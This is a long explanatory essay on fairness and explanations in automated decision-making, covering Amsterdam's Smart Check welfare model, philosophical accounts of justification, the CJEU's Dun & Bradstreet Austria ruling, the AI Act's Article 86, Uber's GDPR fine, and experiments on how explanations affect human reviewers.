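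In an extreme case, the model could wrongly flag 50 people in each of two groups of 1,000, which would fully meet the city's standard. If 900 people in the first group and 100 in the second have nothing to investigate, their risk of being wrongly flagged is about 6% in the first group and 50% in the second. The city's standard is a sensible measure of the burden on a whole community, but a person who filled in her form correctly would probably care more about the false positive rate.

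### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

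The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not fix the bias, so they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems in 40 of 100 applications from people with a Western nationality and in 60 of 100 from people with a non-Western one. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83 gives both groups 50 problem cases. The applications without problems get the opposite weights, 0.83 for the Western group and 1.25 for the non-Western group. Problems are now equally common in both groups, so a characteristic does little to help the model predict problems if it is merely more common among non-Western applicants.

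It made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. The city said in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it assessed applications better than staff did. The entry now lists the algorithm as out of use but still contains both claims.

The team had tried to correct only the bias by nationality. The gap in false discovery rates grew, as expected from the impossibility results, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. A city can check any one of these combinations, but each added characteristic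 leaves fewer people in the group, and soon there are too few to measure bias reliably.

Passing the test after reweighting was also weaker evidence of fairness than it looked, because the team had adjusted the model specifically to remove the gap by nationality. A model that was unfair to parents, or that would be unfair to next year's applicants, could easily have passed.

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check, this time with consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The threshold was probably part of the problem, since it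 was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. Raising it could have reduced the number of flags, but nobody could easily explain why the bias had reversed.

The city's own account is more favorable. According to its research platform, Open Research Amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about performance, but they disagree less about bias than they seem to. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or about 22% more women than men. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The pilot may have been too small to show whether Smart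 Check was biased against women.

Outsiders can examine these figures because city officials ran journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals. European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records with the journalists directly. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first, as far as the organisation knows. The officials could have invented the numbers, but they would have been unlikely to invent ones that made the city's own model look bad, so the unfavourable results are more credible than favourable ones would have been.

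In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. According to Open Research Amsterdam, he did so because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who had managed the pilot, would have liked about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

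Certainty is a strange condition to set, because the caseworkers who took over again could not meet it either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to them was also a decision, and that their process had its own biases. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council drafted in 2024, officials conceded that they could not prevent bias, since every human has it. They planned to add random checks to the investigations that start from a suspicion. This is a good idea, because if investigators look only at people already under suspicion, nobody learns how many errors there are among the rest, and without that figure the city can't know the true base rates of the groups it is comparing.

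### What the Participation Council wanted

The Participation Council, which represented the people Smart Check would screen, had told the city to abandon the system long before the pilot. The council had up to 15 members, drawn from benefit recipients, advocates and interest groups. City staff first presented the plan to them in the autumn of 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that the council had wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

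The members were still unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 the council formally advised the city to stop. It argued that using variables such as year of birth as risk factors was discriminatory. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when, by its figures, only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. And it objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

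The city gave way on the first objection and removed age and other variables. It responded to the second by taking more care to demonstrate responsible use of the data, and it argued in the Algorithm Register that a more accurate model would mean fewer needless investigations. It did much less to address the third. Elected city councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. De Koning doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system.

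The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. None of them risked being investigated if the model was wrong, which raises the question of whether the council's refusal should have counted for more than their approval.

### Public reason

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) defines accountability as an obligation to justify one's conduct to somebody who may impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. It is hard to decide whose standards the justification must meet. Accountability can become a formality if the city's standards apply, but if the applicant's do, a person with unusual views can object to even the most accurate and responsible system.

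Binns's solution is public reason, an idea from Rousseau and Kant that John Rawls and others revived. It requires that rules be justifiable to everyone by principles that all reasonable people share, such as equality of opportunity. For example, an atheist need not obey a rule based only on Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true. Binns applies the requirement to claims about knowledge as well as morality. Reasonable people disagree about whether a correlation in old data is enough to justify a decision, so a city that relies on one must also defend its choice to do so.

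Under this account, Amsterdam owed applicants a defence of its standard and its predictions in terms they could accept. Its argument about spreading the burden of needless investigations was in such terms. The Participation Council's complaint that the data processing was out of proportion to the problem was too, so the city had to answer it on its merits, and calling it emotional did not do that.

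But public reason seems too weak to choose between fairness standards. The city can defend equal false positive shares by appealing to equality. Someone who prefers equal false discovery rates can also appeal to equality, arguing that a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it. So can a blameless applicant who wants equal false positive rates. Public reason excludes grounds such as "foreigners are less honest", but it allows all three of these arguments, and when base rates differ the city generally cannot meet all three standards. A defender of public reason can reply that a democratic vote should decide between the acceptable standards. But Amsterdam's elected councillors had no vote on the standard before the pilot.

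### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could be reasonably rejected by somebody as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. This is a form of contractualism, which *Disability and Contractual Expectations* traces to Kant and distinguishes from the tradition of Hobbes, in which people bargain for their own advantage.

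Scanlon's test compares the strongest complaint any individual has against a principle with the strongest complaint any individual would have against the alternatives. Complaints from different people are not added together, so small benefits to many cannot outweigh a serious burden on one. This would have ruled out one of the city's arguments, which was based on saving €2.4 million a year. That is less than €3 per resident, and nobody could reasonably insist on saving €3 if it meant that officials would search a blameless stranger's home and delay her income.

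The city's argument about debt is stronger, because a person who would otherwise face debt collection has a serious complaint against doing nothing. So does someone whom a caseworker needlessly investigates. To pass the test, Amsterdam would have had to show that Smart Check left nobody with a worse complaint than real alternatives such as caseworkers, random checks or a simpler application form would. Before the pilot, the city had at least the beginnings of such a case, since internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports' figures, the pilot results no longer supported that case.

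The answer also depends on when people make their complaints. Before anyone applies, each person faces only some chance of a needless investigation and might accept it in exchange for a lower chance of debt. Afterwards, one woman has had investigators in her home and gained nothing. Contractualists disagree about which time matters, and if only the later one does, it is hard to see how any screening could be justified to her.

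Many critics think that the test is circular. Suppose a woman rejects Smart Check because it wrongly flags women more often than men. Whether her rejection is reasonable seems to depend on whether unequal error rates are unfair, which is what the test was supposed to determine. Contractualists can answer that a complaint may rest on lost privacy or a delayed payment, which people can recognize as bad without a theory of fairness. This answer works for complaints about the burden of an investigation, but less well for complaints about how investigations are distributed. If the model wrongly flags 100 people, each of them suffers the same investigation whether 50 or 90 of them are women, so the burden on each person can't explain what is wrong with the second case.

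### The right to explanation

Both tests can be applied without telling applicants anything. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people have a right to explanations because they have a strong interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to adjust their behaviour to the rules. Opaque systems threaten this interest, particularly in hierarchical institutions that people cannot choose to avoid. Vredenburgh argues that explanations are necessary to protect it and that the burden of providing them is tolerable. This is a moral argument, separate from the legal right to explanation in EU law.

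The argument applies well to welfare because someone who needs benefits can't choose to apply to a different city. Vredenburgh wants people to have explanations of the rules that produce decisions, both causal (how the rules lead to a result) and normative (why the rules are justified). Smart Check's design made causal explanations fairly easy to give. The city could have told a woman that four addresses on file had pushed her score over 0.56, and she could have replied that two of them were clerical errors. To give a normative explanation, the city would have had to say why moving often should expose anyone to an investigation. A correlation in 3,400 old cases is some reason, but a person who moved often because she could not afford a permanent home may fairly ask for a better reason.

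*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the reasons people want explanations call for something difficult, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, so it would be better to evaluate the systems by their outcomes. The objection about extracting explanations is weak for Smart Check, because the city chose a model that people could read, but the case for evaluating outcomes is much stronger. Like the Finnish borrower, a woman with a perfect explanation of her own score could not have seen how the model treated everyone else, and the city decided to stop because of totals across many applicants.

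Still, the person with the clerical errors in her file needs an explanation so that she can correct her record this month. An evaluation of outcomes at the end of the year will not help her. Vredenburgh's argument supports explaining decisions to individuals, but it gives little support for treating those explanations as evidence that the system is fair.

### Hypothetical and actual acceptance

Under both public reason and Scanlon's contractualism, justification depends on what reasonable people could accept, not on what anyone has accepted. In Amsterdam, the city could claim that a reasonable applicant would accept a model that reduced needless investigations, but the representatives of actual applicants had looked at the model and rejected it.

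In the classic objection to such arguments, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A woman who would have consented if the city had asked her is not bound as she would be if she had actually consented. In practice, the city also decides for itself what a reasonable applicant would think. A city with an unfair model could make the same claim, so the claim is hardly evidence of fairness.

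Actual consent has problems too. People often judge a procedure by whether they got what they wanted. According to Gemeente Amsterdam, applicants the city turned down gave it much lower scores for respect and trust than successful ones did, and most gave a failing mark for satisfaction. Some may have had good grounds for their low scores, but requiring everyone's consent would also give a veto to people the city had refused correctly. Fifteen council members could not consent on behalf of the roughly 35,000 people on benefits either. And people who need the money may consent only because they are afraid to object.

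A reasonable compromise is to treat actual objections as evidence about what people could reasonably accept. The Participation Council's advice is then strong evidence, because its members knew what an investigation is like and gave reasons that others could check. The city changed the model because of one of those reasons. The council also feared that the model would discriminate, and the city could not rule this out after the pilot, although few people can have expected Dutch nationals to be the ones disadvantaged. The city was entitled to overrule the council, and its own guidance in Open Research Amsterdam's *Following up* accepts that some decisions will go against what citizens say. But the city could not then honestly present the consultation as a sign that applicants accepted Smart Check.

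### Can a fairness standard be correct?

Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, worried that the city's many protocols had hidden questions of value, including what bias is. She told the reporters that this was "something you cannot put into a checkbox". If the pilot had produced equal false positive shares for every group, the city could have shown that Smart Check met its standard. If the elected council had debated and approved that standard first, the city could also have shown that it had chosen the standard by a defensible procedure. Neither would have answered IJmker's concern, because neither would have shown that fairness requires equal false positive shares.

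Metaethics asks whether moral claims, such as the claim that Smart Check is fair, can be true and what would make them true. Anti-realists think that no moral facts exist independently of what people think and feel. Some hold that calling Smart Check fair only expresses approval. Others hold that the statement is meant to describe a moral fact, but fails because there are none. Constructivists think that a standard is right because a suitable procedure would select it, so once the city has justified the procedure, it has nothing further to prove.

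Disagreement like the one in Amsterdam is one of the main arguments for these views. An engineer, an investigator and a benefit recipient could agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about which row measures fairness, and another measurement probably wouldn't settle it.

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, reply that disagreement doesn't show that there is no fact to disagree about. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, while the continents were moving. Realists also point to standards that seem wrong however people choose them. If Amsterdam had decided, after an open debate and a fair vote, to investigate everyone with a foreign surname, the standard would still have been wrong. Realists also doubt that relying on procedure avoids the problem, because the claim that the people affected should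 have a say is itself a moral claim. If there is no fact about which standard is right, there is presumably no fact about which procedure is defensible.

The anti-realist can reply to the last point that many more people agree about giving applicants a say than about error rates, and that agreement is all a city needs in practice. The comparison with geology is also imperfect, because measurements of the sea floor eventually helped to end the geologists' argument. But moral arguments can make progress without measurements. The example of the two groups, in which a blameless person's risk is 6% in one and 50% in the other, is a reason to doubt the city's standard, and it might change the mind of someone who had favoured that standard. A city can therefore publish the best objections to its standard and its answers to them, as well as a record of its procedure.

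Realism would not have made Amsterdam's task much easier, though. If an official had announced that she had found the one correct standard, the announcement would not have helped applicants check it, since an official with a bad standard could have announced the same thing. Realists and anti-realists could reasonably ask the city for the same documents. They would differ if everyone in Amsterdam agreed years later that equal false positive shares had been the wrong standard. A realist could say that the city had been mistaken all along, even when nobody objected. An anti-realist could also condemn the old standard, but would have to explain what the city had been mistaken about.

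## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: an explanation that contradicted the decision

Anyone who had Amsterdam's model could read how it reached a score, but people scored by a private company usually have to rely on the company's explanation. In one Austrian case, that explanation seems to have been wrong. A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a woman's €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the assessment worked, the information she received showed that she had very good credit.

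The assessment came from Bisnode Austria, a credit scoring company now called Dun and Bradstreet Austria. The woman, named only as CK in the European Court of Justice's judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

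In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Richard de la Tour (2024) summarises that ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as the Advocate General advising the judges. Without the ruling, Dun and Bradstreet could have objected that it had only supplied a score and that the phone operator had made the decision, and the operator could have said that it didn't know how the score worked.

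Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to tell CK more. The company challenged the order in court, claiming that a trade secret excused it. It lost in October 2019 but still told her nothing new. The City Council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the company had already given her enough information. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court, which referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court answered more than five years after the 2019 ruling.

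### Equal weighting

The company had told CK her score and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. That phrase reveals almost nothing about how the company treated her, although it sounds even-handed.

Suppose a company scores people by averaging three values, for age, address and sex, each from 0 to 100. It gives one woman 80 for her age, 70 for her address and 75 for her sex, so her score is 75. A second company gives the same woman 80, 10 and 30, so her score is 40. Both companies weight the three factors equally, but they give different numbers of points for her address and for being a woman, which is where any discrimination would be. An unfair company could therefore truthfully give the explanation CK received.

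The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the information contradicted the facts, since someone with very good credit can presumably afford €10 a month. There may be an innocent reason, as the company could have produced one profile for the phone operator and shown CK another, a possibility the European judges considered. Even so, the information CK received did not explain why the operator had turned her down.

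CK noticed the problem only because the score she saw contradicted the decision. If the company had sent her a low score and a plausible reason for it, she would have had little to object to. A contradiction is strong evidence that an explanation is false, but a dishonest company can avoid one just by making its explanation match the refusal, so consistency is only weak evidence that an explanation is true.

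### What it would take to check the explanation

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as the limits of an age band.

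The expert also wanted scores that the company had calculated by the same rule for other people, in the six months before and after it scored CK. According to Richard de la Tour, this meant full information on at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation.

Other people's scores matter because a company could invent a formula that produces CK's score. She would enter her own data, get the right answer and conclude that the formula was genuine. Suppose an invented formula has a one in five chance of matching any other person's score. If she tested it on five other people, it would match all five only about once in 3,000 attempts, and it would practically never match 25. A company could still invent the other people, which may be why the expert wanted cases that were not anonymous.

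The Vienna court thought that only this information would let anyone verify what the company had said. Without verification, the court worried, the right to information would be useless, because every company could supply incorrect information. The worry is sound, because an honest company and a dishonest one can send the same letter, which then has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of honesty.

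Passing the expert's check would show that the explanation was faithful, but not that the decision was fair. However, someone with the genuine formula can also test for discrimination by changing "female" to "male" and calculating the score again. CK would then have known about as much as the Finnish ombudsman learned about Svea's scoring. The expert's check would have required disclosing the credit details of 25 strangers in a dispute about a €10 contract.

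### What the Court granted

The European Court of Justice ruled that CK can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" when the company used her data to reach its result. The judges called this a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and she must be able to understand from it which of her personal data the company used.

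A company can't meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court said that for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna judges could find it sufficient if the company told her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

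The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. A company therefore could not comply by using a separate component to find acceptable reasons afterwards, as Benzmüller and Lomfeld's proposal would allow, because those reasons, however good, would not be the ones the company had applied to CK.

The Court rejected the company's position on trade secrets. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the competent regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court may allow full or partial disclosure, but it should not leave the person with nothing. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member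 state can't fix the result in advance.

Such a rule would have helped Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, because a judge could at least have seen how COMPAS turned his answers into a score.

### What the Court did not grant

The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can tell whether it is accurate. The European judges split the problem into parts and gave CK a different remedy for each, without answering yes to the court's question.

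She may check that the company's data about her are correct, but this right comes from the opening sentence of Article 15(1), which covers access to the data, not from the provision on the logic involved. If the contradiction arose because the company never showed her the profile it had made for the phone operator, she can use her right of access to obtain it. If the actual profile differs from the one based on "equal weighting", the company has to explain the difference.

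With these remedies, CK could probably find out which score the operator had used, but she could not test whether the company's next explanation was true. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or order the company to produce other people's scores. It said only that if the information the company owes her includes other people's data, the company must first give those data to the regulator or court.

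The Vienna judges had also asked whether that regulator or court should independently verify the explanation. The answer mentions only weighing the interests to decide how much CK may see. A judge with the formula could run CK's data through it and compare the results, and one who already suspects the company would have good reason to do so. But the ruling does not expressly require this.

There is a case for the Court's restraint, since most people could not do much with a scoring formula and the 25 strangers also have a right to privacy. But Richard de la Tour reports that the Vienna court had a reservation about showing the material only to a judge, because the person concerned may then be unable to check the explanation or contest the decision effectively. She has a right to a true explanation, but she has to trust the company or find an official with time to check it for her. Cryptographic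 proofs that keep a model secret might ease this conflict.

### Several true explanations for one refusal

The Court's suggestion about changes in a person's data amounts to a counterfactual explanation. To find one, a company changes one or more items in the applicant's data, runs the model again, and keeps the changes that turn a refusal into an approval. The explanation is short and readable, doesn't reveal the formula, and may show the applicant what to do next.

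The trouble is that there is rarely only one. Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for each €1,000 of annual income, one point for each year at their current address, eight points for a permanent job and eight points for being a man. It approves anyone with at least 50 points. A woman with an income of €38,000, four years at her address and a temporary job gets 42 points, so the lender refuses her. Any of these changes would have brought her to 50:

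| Change | How the refusal looks if the lender reports only this |
|---|---|
| An income of €46,000 | An ordinary judgment about what she can afford |
| A permanent job | An ordinary judgment about how secure her income is |
| Twelve years at her address | Odd, and of little use to her for another eight years |
| Being a man | Sex discrimination |

All four rows are true, and they describe the same lender's treatment of the same woman. There are also mixed changes, such as earning €5,000 more and having lived at the address three years longer. By Leben's criteria, the first row is positive evidence of fairness, because she might be able to raise her income, but the last row shows that the lender fails the negative check on protected attributes. If she receives only the first row, she may well think the lender treated her fairly.

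That first row is little or no evidence that the lender ignores sex. A lender that ignores sex will always report something other than sex, and so will a lender that counts sex and chooses what to report. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the overseer has learned nothing about discrimination. If the second lender instead picked one of the four rows at random, it would leave out sex three times in four. The ratio would then be 1/0.75, or about 1.33, and an overseer who was 70% confident that the lender ignored sex should become only 76% confident.

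Picking the "smallest" change doesn't solve this, because three of the rows might each seem the smallest, depending on how someone compares €8,000 with a new employment contract or a different sex. A lender has to choose a measure, and people can reasonably disagree about which is best.

The judgment may narrow the lender's choice. The woman must be able to understand which of her data the lender used, so the explanation would have to mention her sex somewhere. The Court also spoke of a variation in "the personal data taken into account", which could mean that the lender must report the effect of each item it used. She would then see all four rows. The judgment does not settle whether this is required, and under a looser reading a single row might be enough.

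Requiring all four rows would be a clear improvement, though the lender would lose some secrecy. A competitor could infer from the table that €1,000 of income counts as much as a year at an address. The table would also fail to show indirect discrimination. If the lender replaced sex with eight points for working in occupations that mostly employ men, sex would not appear in any row.

### Can outsiders detect selective explanations?

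Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied what outsiders can find out when a company selects explanations in this way. They call an explanation cherry-picked if the company's real criterion for choosing explanations would rank a different one first. For example, a lender that prefers explanations with the fewest changes would be cherry-picking if it told a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and more years of work, when being a man would have been enough.

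They found detection is very limited in practice. An auditor with the company's full stated procedure can rerun it and will sometimes catch a mismatch. But if the results match, the auditor has confirmed only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation. The company may have looked at other explanations or criteria and never mentioned them.

An auditor with less access also has to account for chance, because many methods search for counterfactuals partly at random and can return different answers for the same person. In the experiments, this variation was often larger than any effect of selection on the usual measures of quality, so selected explanations looked statistically like honest ones. Detecting selection is hardest for people who have only the explanations. Even if CK and other customers pooled their letters, it would be infeasible in almost all realistic situations.

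The experiments used one standard dataset and a few related methods, so the amount of variation may differ with other data or methods. But whatever the dataset, rerunning one procedure can't reveal which alternatives a company tried and didn't disclose.

An overseer with black-box access can resubmit the woman's application as a man's, which is more effective than studying the letters. This reveals the missing row in the table directly, whatever the company's reason for leaving it out. The method works only if the company runs the test on the same model it uses for real customers, and it doesn't help a customer who can't submit tests.

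Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should reduce companies' freedom to choose their explanations, rather than rely on catching them afterwards. They want companies to disclose the complete procedure, including any random settings, and to fix those settings by a policy declared in advance. They also suggest common standards for whole industries such as banking. If every bank had to use the same method and the same measure of the smallest change, a letter that mentioned only income would be stronger evidence that the bank had not counted sex, because a bank that did count it could no longer choose a method that left it out of the letter.

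### Article 86 of the AI Act

GDPR's Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may try to avoid it by having an employee approve the software's output. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is broader. It applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

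These high-risk systems are those listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes AI for credit assessment, employment and education. Someone like CK would probably have to ask the phone operator for an explanation, because Article 86 places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system and takes the decision. The operator may know little more than the score. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 gives consumers no way to check whether an explanation is true.

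Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the main duties attached to them. For Annex III systems, both now apply from 2 December 2027. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows.

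If a lender refuses a woman credit in December 2026, she can point out that Article 86 is in force and that credit assessment is on the list. The lender can reply that the right applies only to high-risk systems and that the rules for classifying them do not yet apply. Both arguments seem reasonable. Older systems may remain outside the rules for longer, because the amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

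For now, people in CK's position still depend mainly on the GDPR, which may also change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to it, which were still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendments became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. In the regulator's view, Uber had not given its drivers enough information to know that software was making decisions about them. CK did receive an explanation, but it contradicted the decision.

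The case began in 2020, when a human rights association complained on behalf of French drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports 171 complainants and incidents between 2018 and 2022.

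The regulator found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The suspected fraud included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Deactivated drivers could not earn money through Uber. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions, and says Uber has since stopped the violations.

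Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's response that its policies provide for human review and let drivers dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

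That figure is relevant to whether the fine is too large, but it covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, while the case also concerns temporary suspensions over several years. We can't infer much from the size of the fine about how many drivers were deactivated or suspended, because the regulator calculated it as a fraction of Uber's annual turnover. The decision also doesn't show that the drivers were innocent, because the regulator applied a standard of procedural fairness. A driver who really did take needless detours was still entitled to know how Uber made its decisions.

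Uber's policies are fairly weak evidence that a human made the decisions, because a company whose staff approved every deactivation in seconds could have the same policies. Records of how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they overruled the software would be more convincing. Even these records would not show whether the reviewers had judged well, since a score and a plausible explanation can also sway a reviewer.

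## Parole and loan experiments: what explanations do to human reviewers

Uber's defence relied on human review, and so do many policies on automated decisions. A person who sees the software's output, ideally with an explanation, is supposed to notice when it is unfair and overrule it. Researchers can test this by giving people cases to decide and varying what they see with each one.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) ran a parole experiment with 48 lay people in the United States. The group had equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to candidates after reading their profiles, which included a photo, personal details, criminal record and current charge.

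The profiles came from the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute, but the researchers copied each criminal history so that it appeared equally often for men and women and for Black and white candidates. Half of the candidates in each group had reoffended, so base rates were equal and the fairness standards that were incompatible in the COMPAS dispute did not have to conflict.

Everyone worked under three conditions, in varying order:

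- They made 8 decisions alone.
- They made 16 decisions with a line of text in which an AI recommended granting or denying parole.
- They made 32 decisions with the recommendation and a chart of the AI's bias.

On the chart, a dashed red line marked how biased the AI was overall and against which ethnic group, and bars showed how much each piece of information contributed to the bias. "Bias" meant a gap between ethnic groups in PPV, the share of people denied parole who did reoffend. There was no AI, so the researchers set the recommendations to be right exactly half the time and filled the charts using a random number generator, with half showing high bias and half low.

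To score fairness, the researchers compared how each participant treated Black and white candidates, and men and women, on five measures. They ignored the direction of each gap, so that one person's harshness towards white candidates couldn't cancel out another's harshness towards Black candidates. The average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with recommendations and charts. The gap in false positive rates fell from 40 points to 20 and then 17. Seven of the ten gaps shrank significantly, but the gaps in PPV, which the charts were about, did not.

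PPV itself rose from 45% to 53% and then 63%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Participants agreed with 59% of the recommendations without charts and 57% with them. Someone who ignored the recommendations would have agreed with about 50%. The charts also lowered the platform's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

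### What 48 people can show

The sample of 48 people is small but usable, because each participant serves as their own comparison. The estimates are still imprecise. Adding the charts to the recommendations raised PPV by about 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1 point to nearly 18.

The unequal number of decisions is a bigger problem. A participant deciding alone saw four Black and four white candidates. If she judged three of one group and two of the other correctly, she had a gap of 25 points, even if she had no bias at all. Luck matters less over 32 decisions. The table compares the reported gaps with the average gap that luck alone would give an unbiased reviewer who is right 60% of the time:

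| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reported accuracy gap by race | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from luck alone | 27 points | 19 points | 14 points |

So most or all of the improvement could have come from asking more questions. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers did not matter significantly, but that conclusion is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

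The rise in PPV is also doubtful. Since half the candidates reoffended, people who are right 60% of the time must be correct in more than half of their denials, taken together. The reported 45% can only be an average of individual percentages, in which a participant who denied parole once counts as much as one who denied it six times. Each participant made only eight decisions, so this average is unreliable.

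The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that fairness charts make reviewers fairer. There is better evidence that the charts are harder to use, although answering 32 questions may also have annoyed people. Even a real improvement would be hard to explain, because random charts contain no information about the recommendations. The researchers say they don't know why participants behaved more fairly. An unfair AI could also have come with a reassuring chart, and the participants had no way to check.

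### Gender and its proxies

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested explanations of a real model that they had deliberately made biased. They took loans from the lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower a gender so that 60% of the men but 40% of the women had repaid on time. The model trained on these data favoured men.

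The 350 participants judged whether each loan applicant would repay on time. They saw the applicant's loan amount, loan purpose, occupation, employment status and state, and the model's prediction. Some participants also saw the applicant's gender. The others saw the applicant's university instead, and their version of the model also used university instead of gender. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which made university a proxy for gender. A proxy is a trait that can stand in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated.

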